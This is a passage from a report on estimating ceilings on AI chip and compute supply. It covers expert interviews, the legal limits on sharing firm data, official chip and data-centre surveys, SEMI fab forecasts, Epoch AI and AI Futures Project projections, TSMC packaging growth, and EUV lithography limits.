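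Eight of the 35 interviewees (23%) described TSMC as a bottleneck. Many expected high-end AI chips to face shortages like those of the COVID years. They were right about the direction, since chip production was a binding constraint by May 2026. But the interviews contain no estimate of how many wafers TSMC could make. The 23% is also easy to misread, because the interviews had no common list of questions. The other 27 may have disagreed, or the interviewer may never have raised the subject.

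TSMC is also missing from the newsletter's list of the experts' former employers, which includes Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Intel and GlobalFoundries. Much of what the experts knew about TSMC therefore came from competing with it or buying from it. A former employee of GlobalFoundries, a rival chip manufacturer, said that when capacity is scarce, TSMC looks first at contract terms, then favours customers who offer better prices and larger future orders. This account may well be accurate, and it would help an estimator judge what share of wafers AI companies could get, but it comes from a competitor.

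Someone who had worked inside TSMC could say much more, though some of what they knew would go out of date sooner than the rest. An engineer who left a packaging plant a year ago still knows how long the last production line took to reach full output, which steps caused the delays, and whether managers padded their schedules. Those facts change slowly. The delivery schedule the engineer saw for tools arriving in 2028 may also still be roughly right, because the firm had to order early. What the engineer knows about the plant's yield and order book is probably out of date.

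Output figures go out of date fastest. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 58% every six months, so a manager who remembers the rate from six months ago exactly will give a number 37% below today's.

UncoverAlpha concentrated on interviews from the previous six months for this reason. But a recent interview can still contain old information, since a person who spoke last month may have left the firm two years earlier. An estimator should record when each respondent last saw the relevant figures, and ask more about procedures and past delays than about present output.

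Financial incentives can also distort the answers. Paid experts have a reason to sound well informed. UncoverAlpha's author disclosed owning shares in TSMC, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and promoted AlphaSense under a partnership. Many investors also read the same transcripts, so several analysts who agree may all be repeating one person.

### What respondents may not say

Confidentiality agreements usually still bind employees after they leave, and trade-secret law can protect information about yields and customers' orders even without an agreement. A former employee can explain in general terms how a factory installs tools, but may break the law by disclosing its delivery schedule.

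Securities law limits what people can tell investors. In the United States, an employee who passes important unpublished information to a trader, in breach of a duty to the employer and for personal gain, can be guilty of insider trading along with the trader. In 2011, a former account manager at the chipmaker TSMC pleaded guilty to conspiracy after selling hedge funds confidential figures on orders and shipments through the expert network Primary Global Research.

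Executives speaking for a US company must also follow Regulation Fair Disclosure, which bars them from giving investors and analysts important information before the public gets it. The regulation makes an exception for listeners who agree to keep the information confidential. Micron could therefore describe its undisclosed expansion plans to a researcher who signed such an agreement, but the researcher couldn't publish them. Foreign companies such as TSMC are exempt from the regulation, though not from the law on insider trading.

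Competition law applies when rivals learn each other's plans. If Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron each knew how much memory the others intended to make, all three could hold back output and keep prices high. Exchanging such plans can break the law even if the firms never agree on anything. Memory makers have particular reason to be careful, because Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) both pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices.

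Surveys of competing firms usually keep individual answers private by having an independent body collect them and publish only totals. For years, US competition authorities treated a survey as generally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five firms contributed to each figure, and no firm accounted for more than 25% of it. The authorities wrote these conditions for health care, but other industries also relied on them until they were withdrawn in 2023.

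A survey of AI memory could not have met the conditions, since only three firms make nearly all of it. If the three planned to produce 100,000, 90,000 and 60,000 wafers a month, and the collector published the total of 250,000, the smallest firm could subtract its own 60,000 and learn that its rivals planned 190,000 between them. If it also had a good idea of one rival's plan from tool orders, it could estimate the other's. Publishing only totals gives no protection for EUV lithography tools, because ASML is the only maker. It works much better for data centres, which have hundreds of operators.

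An estimator could avoid this by publishing only the ceiling for the whole chain. A rival couldn't tell from a ceiling of 45 GW whether memory, packaging or power set it, so the rival would learn little about any one firm. But readers couldn't check the estimate or see which stage to expand.

Complete anonymity would prevent the collector from adjusting a firm's plan for its track record, because the collector would not know which firm gave the plan. The answers should therefore be anonymous to readers but not to the collector.

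### Making firms answer

Governments, unlike researchers, can require firms to answer. During the global chip shortage of 2021, the US Department of Commerce asked chip producers and buyers about their inventories, orders and bottlenecks. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she might make it compulsory if firms held back.

The legal basis for a compulsory questionnaire in the United States would be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand reports and subpoena records to assess the industries on which national defence depends. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The act also restricts publication of information that firms supply in confidence. However, much of the world's advanced chip production is in Taiwan and South Korea, where an American subpoena is harder to enforce.

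Some chipmakers objected to the questions, which covered the largest customers for each product. Samsung, SK Hynix and the South Korean government worried about exposing trade secrets. TSMC replied but said it had left out data on individual customers.

The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reports more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer. Not all were complete. Shepardson (2022), in *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*, quotes Raimondo as saying that "in a few instances" the department "didn't really get what we needed". The department planned to follow up with those firms individually and to contact companies that had not responded.

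The result that drew the most attention was a fall in buyers' median inventory from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 days in 2021. A factory with so little stock might have to stop work if its supplier closed for two or three weeks. But Knight points out in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* that the median rests on only 25 buyers. The data were also about four months old when the department released them.

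The figure also covers only the 160 components that firms had named as hardest to buy, according to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*. This makes the fall look larger than it was for chips in general. Components that buyers call scarce in 2021 will have low stocks that year, while their 2019 stocks were probably more ordinary. Asking AI companies about their "most difficult" component will produce the same distortion. It is better to choose the components before asking, or to draw a random sample from everything the firm buys.

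The request was more useful for finding which stage of production limited supply. Respondents mainly blamed a lack of wafer production capacity, but also mentioned materials, assembly, testing and packaging. They didn't expect the shortage to end within six months. The worst shortages were in older types of chip for products such as cars and medical devices, so the results can't be used directly to estimate AI compute.

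The department also cited an industry figure that implies a rough short-term limit on output. Chip factories had been running at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, so even reaching 100% would have raised output by at most about 11%. Any larger increase would have required new equipment or better yields.

Any government would find it harder to use compulsion to establish how much new equipment firms could have added, and how soon. It can subpoena records that a firm already has, such as tool orders and construction schedules, but it can't obtain an estimate of the most the firm could have added if nobody there has ever worked one out.

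### Official surveys of data centres

The US government has no comprehensive survey of how much electricity data centres use, so it relies on models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) presents one built at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The model starts from planned shipments of computing equipment, then estimates how much power each device and its cooling will use. Its central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, an average draw of about 74 GW. That is 11.8% of US electricity, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. These figures cover all data centres, including those that don't run AI. Because the model depends on planned shipments, its estimates will be wrong if buyers cancel orders or suppliers deliver late.

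The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, is now trying to measure data centres' energy consumption directly. It began three voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026, using web forms in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies to approach and planned to ask each about at least one data centre. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, servers, cooling and site characteristics.

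One site per company is enough to test whether operators understand a question, but not to estimate a total, especially if companies can choose the site. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which had pressed for a compulsory survey, complained that the pilots were voluntary and covered only a fraction of the country's data centres. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, defended them as a necessary step in his reply to Warren that April. According to EIA (2026), he planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September and then a compulsory national survey.

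Abbey had reason to be careful. In 2024, his agency used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, which also run large numbers of specialised chips. Kearney reports that the agency halted the survey after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive.

The agency proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27, 2026. It would go to every US data centre whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on it, or about 8.7 hours per response. The agency would publish only aggregate figures. The proposal doesn't specify whether answering would be compulsory. The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

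The first survey, in 2027, would collect data for the previous year, so it wouldn't show what operators expect to add in 2028 or 2029. It could still improve estimates of the ceiling for those years. To convert a limit on grid power into a limit on chips, estimators need to know how much electricity a data centre uses for each megawatt of computing equipment. They now take that number from models or from a few sites, and a good national figure would make the conversion easier.

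The form could be far more useful for forecasting if the agency added two questions, asking each operator how many megawatts it has under construction and when it expects to switch them on. After a few years, the agency could compare the answers with what happened and calculate realisation ratios, as Australia's statistics bureau does for capital spending.

The Energy Department has already asked for something similar from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes a filing in which the department argued for continuously tracking whether large projects enter service or are "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". The department wanted to charge the cost of new power plants to the customers who caused it. The same records would show what fraction of promised data centres enter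 service on time.

### Wording a question about capacity

Factory managers interpret a plant's "capacity" differently. One will give the output of the best week on record, while another will give what the plant can produce with its present staff. The US Census Bureau has dealt with this problem for decades in its survey of plant capacity in American manufacturing.

The bureau asks managers for the value of what their plant produced in the quarter and the value of what it could have produced at full capability. It defines full capability as the most the plant could reasonably be expected to make under normal and realistic conditions. It tells managers to count only machinery that is in place and ready to run, to allow for ordinary maintenance, and to assume a work schedule they could sustain. They should also assume that labour, materials and utilities are fully available and that the plant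 makes its usual mix of products.

The assumption about materials is right for a calculation that takes the minimum over several stages, even though it may look unrealistic when memory is scarce. Suppose a packaging plant could process 80,000 wafers a month but expects enough memory for only 60,000. If its manager answers 60,000, the estimator will think that packaging is a bottleneck. If the manager has underestimated the memory supply, the ceiling will also be too low. The manager should answer 80,000 and let the memory makers report the limit on memory.

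Two other parts of the definition suit AI compute less well. It assumes a factory's usual mix of products, which excludes switching from phone chips to AI chips, one of the quickest ways to expand supply. It also counts only the machinery in place, which limits the answer to the near future. To estimate a ceiling for 2029, the interviewer would have to ask the firm to count every tool that could be installed and working by then instead.

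The bureau has also asked how much a plant could sustain in a national emergency, when managers can add shifts and ignore the extra cost. The answer is closer to a ceiling because it reflects what is physically possible rather than what is profitable. An estimator could ask a memory maker both versions of the question, along with the two earlier questions about today's prices and full prepayment.

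### Counting factories one by one

SEMI, an industry association whose members make chips and the equipment and materials for them, sells a forecast that tracks individual factories. The third-quarter edition of its *World Fab Forecast* (2026) lists 1,612 factories and production lines, including 150 that might start volume production in 2026 or later. For each entry, SEMI's analysts record details such as spending, technology and expected capacity growth. Non-members pay $11,100 a year for a subscription.

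SEMI's analysts start with public information, such as company filings, spending plans and schedules for expanding production, and then check it with the firms. An older description of SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* mentions up to 50 inquiries a week and periodic company visits, and SEMI (2023) lists interviews with executives among its methods. Starting from public plans makes these conversations easier, because an executive who won't volunteer a secret date may still correct a published one. But SEMI doesn't publish how its analysts word their questions or what they do when an executive's answer conflicts with a public document, and outsiders can't tell how much of any forecast comes from the interviews.

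SEMI also estimates how likely each future factory is to go ahead, which many lists of announced projects don't do. The total alone doesn't show these estimates. In September 2019, for example, SEMI expected construction to begin on 18 factory projects in 2020. SEMI's *Fabs Valued at Nearly $50 Billion to Start Construction in 2020* (2019) rated ten of them, worth more than $35 billion, as highly probable and the other eight, worth more than $14 billion, as having a low probability.

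The headline figure of nearly $50 billion is the sum of the two groups. If the likely projects had a 90% chance of starting and the unlikely ones 30%, the expected total would have been about $36 billion. Adding up everything is more defensible for estimating a ceiling, which assumes that nearly all the projects go ahead. But the list leaves out unannounced projects, and this omission matters more for later years.

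SEMI's forecast for advanced chips is the part most relevant to AI. SEMI (2025) projected in June 2025 that the world's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below would rise by about 69% in four years:

| Year | Wafers per month | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 850,000 | |
| 2025 | 982,000 | 15% |
| 2026 | 1.16 million | 18% |
| 2028 | 1.4 million | about 10% a year |

The slower growth after 2026 may partly reflect how SEMI makes its forecast. In mid-2025, its analysts could list the new factories due to open by 2028, because firms had to have started them already. But firms could still decide in 2026 to upgrade existing factories in time for 2028, and a 2025 list would not include those upgrades. Consistent with this, SEMI had raised its forecast of 2027 capacity for the category that includes logic chips by the third quarter of 2026.

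At least one of SEMI's industry-wide forecasts has held up well. SEMI (2022) predicted that factories using 12-inch wafers would have a capacity of 9.2 million wafers a month in 2025. In June 2025, SEMI forecast 11.1 million for 2028, after average growth of 7% a year from the end of 2024. That implies about 9.1 million for 2025, within about 2% of the earlier prediction. This is a weak test, since SEMI produced both numbers and the second was still partly a forecast. The total also includes a lot of capacity for memory chips and older logic chips, so it could be right even if the forecast for advanced chips was badly wrong.

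Converting the advanced forecast into AI capacity requires an assumption that SEMI doesn't supply. At 1.4 million wafers a month, factories could process 16.8 million a year. If AI chips got a fifth of these, 67% of the dies worked and each gigawatt needed 16,000 good wafers, as in the earlier worked example, the limit would be about 140 GW a year. That estimate is too high for today's best AI chips, because SEMI's category includes 7-nanometre lines that can't make them.

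AI's share of the wafers is again the most uncertain input. A share of 10% to 30% gives a limit of 70 to 210 GW, while a 10% error in SEMI's count would move the 140 GW estimate by only 14 GW. The estimator would therefore learn less from a better list of factories than from asking TSMC's other large customers, such as Apple, how many wafers they have reserved for 2028 and at what price they would give them up.

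## Epoch AI's estimate of chip output to 2030 from company plans

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips the industry could make by 2030, mostly from chip companies' public statements about their growth. It was part of a study of whether developers could keep increasing the computing power used to train their largest models about fourfold a year. On that trend, training the largest model of 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 took.

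Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow. It expected electric power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips, while training data and communication delays between chips would allow larger runs. The chip estimate, a median of 100 million H100-equivalents for training, is calculated from a series of growth rates and shares, several of which can now be checked.

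### From growth rates to 100 million chips

Epoch AI had four public growth figures to work from. TSMC planned to expand CoWoS packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and SK Hynix projected that demand for HBM would grow by 60% a year. TSMC also expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50% a year for five years, and AMD expected demand for data-centre chips to grow by 70% a year through 2027. Only the CoWoS figure is a plan to expand production. The other three are forecasts of demand, which depends partly on prices.

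Higher prices account for part of any sales growth, so Epoch AI reduced TSMC's 50% to about 35% growth in the number of chips, and AMD's 70% to about 60%. The conversion was loose, since the formula in the study's footnote subtracts the yearly rise in TSMC's operating margin, which was five percentage points, and would give 45%. The difference hardly affects the result, because Epoch AI then adopted a range of 30% to 100% a year, which also covers the recent growth of CoWoS.

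A range that wide makes a large difference after six years. The table below is a simplified version of the calculation, not Epoch AI's own simulation. It starts with two million H100s made in 2024, the top of the range that Epoch AI cited for that year, and assumes that each year's chips are 40% faster than the last, roughly the historical rate. It also assumes that one company has a quarter of the world's chips and uses 80% of them for training. Epoch AI assumed the same 80% and a company share of 10% to 40%.

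| Growth in chips made per year | World total by end of 2030 (H100-equivalents) | One company's training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 159 million | 32 million |
| 60% | 455 million | 91 million |
| 100% | 1.5 billion | 300 million |

Epoch AI's published median was 100 million chips, with an 80% interval from 20 million to 400 million. The simplified version comes close to all three numbers. The median is how many chips one well-supplied company could use in a single training run. The world total would be about five times as large, so quoting 100 million as a forecast of global supply understates what Epoch AI expected.

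AI chip sales have so far exceeded every path in the table. The 60% path reaches 6.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and the 100% path reaches 7.6 million, but Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold about 20 million by then. Most of the gap comes from the paths' starting point of two million H100s, which leaves out Google's TPUs and every other AI chip of 2024. Growth explains less of the gap, since new computing power in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, while the table's paths grow 1.8-, 2.2- and 2.8-fold a year.

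Growth near the top of Epoch AI's range also fits a later statement from TSMC. According to *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, TSMC said in May 2026 that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 82% a year. To reach Epoch AI's median of 455 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, the world's stock has to grow about 1.9-fold a year from the end of 2025. It tripled in 2025, so the median now looks attainable even if growth slows considerably.

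### An upper bound with ordinary factory growth

In its main projection, Epoch AI assumed that about 20% of the most advanced wafers would go to AI chips. Epoch AI also published an upper bound, which assumed that TSMC would devote all its capacity at 5 nanometres and below to AI chips from 2024 to 2030, and that packaging and memory would never run short. Under those assumptions, the largest training run would use 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ operations, compared with 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ in the main projection.

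The scenario makes an extreme assumption about who gets the wafers, but it keeps the main projection's assumption that output of leading-edge wafers would grow by 5% to 20% a year. Between 2014 and 2023, TSMC increased its capital spending by 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8% a year. Epoch AI calculated that capacity might grow by 27% a year if spending growth rose to 50% a year, but used the lower range.

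Output seems to have grown faster than that. Epoch AI estimated TSMC's output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers at 2.2 million a year at the start of 2024. It later estimated worldwide output at 3.2 to 3.5 million for the twelve months to August 2025, of which TSMC makes about 90%. Those figures imply that TSMC's output grew by 23% to 32% a year. Both estimates come from dividing revenue by estimated wafer prices, so an error in the prices could account for some of the growth. Even so, the upper bound isn't a strict ceiling, because TSMC could exceed it by building factories faster than it did in the past.

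### TSMC's packaging plan and what followed

The CoWoS plan has the best later evidence. TSMC announced at a symposium in May 2024 that it would expand CoWoS capacity by over 60% a year until at least 2026, more than quadrupling it from its 2023 level (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*). Epoch AI cited a projection of 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month for the end of 2024. The plan figures below assume growth of 60% a year from the middle of that range.

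| End of year | Plan: 60% a year from 34,000 wafers a month | Later market estimates | Midpoint divided by plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.29 |
| 2026 | 87,000 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.49 |

The estimates in the third column are market reports, not company figures. The 2026 estimate comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which relays a June report in Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*. It is a forecast, and no firm count for the end of 2026 exists yet. If the forecast is about right, TSMC will end the period with 50% more capacity than the plan implied.

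The ratio depends heavily on the starting year for the 60% annual growth. TSMC stated its plan relative to 2023, when capacity was about 14,500 wafers a month. Three years of 60% growth from that level gives only 59,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, which raises the ratio to 2.2. The starting year matters so much because TSMC expanded by far more than 60% in 2024, so quadrupling from 2023 would have required growth of only about 32% a year in 2025 and 2026.

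TSMC's own growth forecasts confirm that its early figures were low. In September 2024, according to TrendForce, the company expected CoWoS capacity to grow by over 50% a year from 2022 to 2026, which multiplies it by 5.1. In May 2026 it forecast over 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which multiplies it by 18.9. If both rates were exact, capacity would have to grow 3.7-fold in 2027 alone. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports a more plausible history from Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, who said in August 2026 that capacity had nearly doubled each year for three years. Three doublings from 14,500 make 116,000, close to the market estimates for 2026.

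TSMC said "over 60%" and "more than quadruple". These are minimums, so higher capacity is consistent with them, but they are a poor basis for estimating a maximum. Someone who took 87,000 as the most TSMC could package by the end of 2026 would have set the limit far too low. Epoch AI's wider range did better, since doubling twice from 34,000 gives 136,000, which covers the midpoint of the market estimates but not the top.

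Analysts outside TSMC made the same error when forecasting two years ahead, but not one year ahead. In late 2024, TrendForce reported that institutional investors expected 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 at the end of 2026. The 2025 figure equals the midpoint of later estimates, but the 2026 figure is about 30% below them.

Lead times probably explain the difference. He said in September 2024 that TSMC had cut the time it takes to build a packaging plant to less than two years, down from three to five. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. So in late 2024, the plants that would be running a year later were already built or under construction, but TSMC still had time to add plants and tools for 2026. TSMC can adjust packaging to demand much faster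 than it can adjust wafer production, so plans for packaging become unreliable sooner.

Chen's article describes the figure in its title, at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, as "market chatter". The figure is consistent with TrendForce's report that TSMC plans to expand CoWoS by more than 60% by 2027, since a 60% increase from 130,000 is 208,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news story, gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and 260,000 for 2028. These reports may well come from the same few suppliers and investors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

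TrendForce's June report also uses the figure 200,000, but for the number of wafers a month that the whole industry could approach in 2026. That total includes 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at TSMC's packaging partners, so counting TSMC alone would miss nearly a third of it.

Even a correct wafer count doesn't give the number of chips, because packages are getting larger. TSMC measures package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle packages in volume and plans 14-reticle packages for 2028, each with room for about ten large computing dies and 20 stacks of memory. A wafer can hold only about 40% as many of the larger packages, though each would do far more computation. Converting a forecast of packaging wafers for 2028 into a number of chips therefore also requires a forecast of package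 designs.

### Which component ran short

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI treated packaging and memory as the main limits on chip production and expected no shortage of logic wafers. It calculated that two million H100s would take only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre output. It later found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and of the HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. It has since revised these shares slightly, but the pattern has not changed.

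Epoch AI got these shares by converting chip sales into wafers and memory and adding what Nvidia and AMD held in inventory. It then divided the result by the total supply at the time the factories did the work, which was weeks before the chips shipped. Because capacity was growing quickly, this shift lowers the CoWoS supply for 2025 chips to 580,000–625,000 wafers, from about 645,000 for the calendar year.

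Epoch AI estimates use and supply separately, so its simulations can show four companies using more than the world makes, which is impossible. Epoch AI reports that this almost never happens for CoWoS in 2025 and happens about 5% of the time for HBM. These rates give some reassurance that the inputs are consistent with each other.

A high share of CoWoS capacity going to AI chips is good evidence of a bottleneck, because Epoch AI compares use with what TSMC's packaging lines could process. A high share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is weaker evidence, because Epoch AI measures HBM supply by the size of the market, using Micron's estimates of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. AI chips are almost the only use for HBM, so their share of the market would be close to 100% even if memory makers had idle production lines.

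The share also changes for reasons unrelated to capacity. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM went to buyers other than the four designers, probably because Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of new US export controls. When the controls took effect, those buyers left the market and the four designers' share jumped.

Customers' behavior is better evidence that memory limited output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) says that all three makers had effectively sold out, and that large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV tools to equip them. Customers would have no reason to make such offers if there were spare capacity. This supports Epoch AI's view that memory replaced packaging as the main bottleneck during 2025. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

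Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint because designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, without waiting for a new factory. In 2025, however, they would have lacked the memory to turn those extra wafers into chips. By September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) was reporting shortages of TSMC's two newest logic processes and of packaging. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometre process that Apple also depends on, and Amazon had recently obtained more 3-nanometre capacity for its own designs.

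In August 2026, Jun He, TSMC's head of packaging, named two bottlenecks: memory and ABF substrates, the layered boards that connect a finished package to the rest of the server. Epoch AI's tracking of chip components doesn't cover substrates separately, so a ceiling on chip output based on its three components could be too high. He has an obvious interest in pointing to other companies' products, but his warning is specific enough to check with substrate makers.

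### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*. It projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and the quantity produced would grow 1.65-fold.

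Dean treated company plans differently than Epoch AI did. TSMC had announced that its packaging would grow 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix projected the same growth for memory demand. But production of both had grown about 2.5-fold in 2024, so Dean expected the companies to exceed their figures and assumed that raw capacity would double each year. He then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which reduced it to about 1.65-fold a year.

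Annual doubling was a good guess for packaging capacity. From a midpoint of 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024, it gives 150,000 at the end of 2026, about 15% above the current market midpoint of 130,000. TSMC's growth rate of 60% a year gives 96,000, which is 26% below that midpoint.

The total forecast for the end of 2025 also looks accurate, but its parts do not. The later estimates in this table are Epoch AI's, and the 2024 stock is the 2025 stock divided by three.

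| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at end of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | 8.5 million | 5–7 million |
| Growth in annual production, 2024 to 2025 | 2.2-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Stock at end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 20 million sold, about 16 million operating |
| Power needed at end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |

Dean overestimated the starting stock of chips and underestimated its growth rate, and the errors largely cancelled by the end of 2025. They won't keep cancelling, because the starting stock matters less each year relative to the growth rate. Companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the trend since 2024, the cumulative total will reach about 53 million by the end of the year, compared with Dean's 40 million. Another year at that rate would take it past 100 million in the autumn of 2027,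 a few months earlier than Dean forecast. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin.

Dean's forecast was nearly right about the world's computing power but too low by about half on the electricity needed to run it. Dean's numbers imply about 0.8 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's imply 1.5.

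The AI Futures Project has since become more cautious about later years. Its 2025 work put global capacity at 435 GW by 2030, according to Europe 2031, whose own forecast draws on it. In later work, still unpublished when Europe 2031 was written, the Project expects annual growth to fall from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of the supply of EUV tools. Europe 2031 adopts this slowdown and forecasts about 370 GW by 2031, 15% below the earlier figure for 2030. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the Project also expects growth in training compute to slow.

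The outlook for 2030 has thus fallen even though chip production has exceeded the original forecast. Both are possible because TSMC can add packaging plants within two years, so packaging plans are a poor guide to chip output at the end of the decade, when the number of lithography machines may matter more. Dean had expected wafer production to slow the growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027.

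### What private interviews could have added

Neither forecast cites interviews with chip or memory makers. Epoch AI did consult experts about power and networking, and learned from them that data centres use about 40–50% of their rated capacity on average. For chips, it relied on company statements, revenue and press reports. Dean describes his sources as public information that is "scarce and uncertain".

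Interviews would have helped most with facts about the present. In 2024, Epoch AI could only estimate that the industry was making between 100,000 and 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month. A planner at TSMC could have removed most of that threefold uncertainty about current output. Dean could have asked server makers how much power their systems drew per chip, and cloud companies how many chips they had installed. Both answers existed in April 2025 and bear directly on his errors in estimating power use and the starting stock of chips.

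Epoch AI thought SK Hynix's figure of 60% growth in demand probably referred to revenue. If prices rose by 10% a year, 60% more revenue would mean 45% more memory, which is also one analyst firm's forecast for growth in production volume. An interviewer might have settled what the figure meant by asking SK Hynix for the growth in gigabytes.

Someone who asked TSMC for its packaging plan in mid-2024 would probably have heard the same 60%, perhaps with a clearer starting point, since much of the capacity that opened in 2026 must have come from later decisions. TSMC had its own reasons to commit slowly. To find the upper limit, an interviewer would have had to ask how many wafers a month TSMC could package by December 2026 if customers prepaid in full.

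He might have declined to answer. At a conference in September 2024, he joked that he had left numbers out of his presentation because customers complained so often about the shortage. No customers are present at a confidential interview, but the person answering may still worry that a figure will reach a customer or a competitor.

The occasion also affects what executives say about the present. Asked about competition from Intel's packaging, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors on July 16, 2026, that CoWoS capacity remained "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Less than four weeks later, Jun He told a technical conference that TSMC was "very close" to meeting demand. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described packaging as still strained, citing a report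 that TSMC has not confirmed. All three descriptions could be true if the line was running at full capacity while its backlog of orders shrank. An interviewer could avoid having to interpret such descriptions by asking both executives how many wafers were ordered and how many TSMC could deliver each month.

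## Ceilings set by lithography machines and by trained workers

TSMC can now build a packaging plant in less than two years, so a list of today's plants is a poor guide to packaging capacity in 2030. A list of EUV tools is more useful for forecasting that far ahead, because ASML, their only maker, can't expand quickly. In March 2026, Patel used the number of tools to estimate that the world could make about 200 GW of AI chips a year by the end of the decade. He expects these tools to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029.

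### From machines to gigawatts

Chipmakers build a chip in layers. For each layer, a lithography tool projects light onto a coated wafer in the pattern of a mask, which works like a stencil. A wafer of 3-nanometre chips needs about 70 masks. EUV tools print the 20 or so finest patterns, and older tools print the rest. A pass is one trip of a whole wafer through an EUV tool.

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM, the type of memory in an HBM stack. At 20 EUV passes each, the 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. They average only about five passes each, because memory makers use EUV for just a few layers.

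Patel assumes that a tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 tools for each gigawatt made per year

He rounds this up to 3.5. He thinks 250 to 300 tools are already in use, and expects ASML to deliver about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, that would be enough for 200 GW a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

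The 200 GW is the annual rate that factories could reach at the end of 2030. They would make less during that year, because ASML flies each tool to the customer in pieces and needs many months to rebuild and test it. If installation takes six months, the average number of tools working in 2030 is roughly the number delivered by the end of 2029. With 275 tools at the start of 2026 and deliveries that rise evenly between Patel's figures, the average is about 605 tools, enough to make 173 GW of chips.

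### How many of the tools AI could use

The calculation assumes that every tool makes AI chips, which Patel acknowledges won't happen. If AI gets half of the tools, the limit falls to 100 GW a year. Europe 2031 calculates that a fleet reaching 700 tools by 2031 could in theory make 780 to 870 GW of AI capacity from 2026 onwards, or 390 to 430 GW with half the tools. Its forecast of about 370 GW is just below the lower range, but this is a weak check on the forecast because it already assumes that EUV tools will slow growth.

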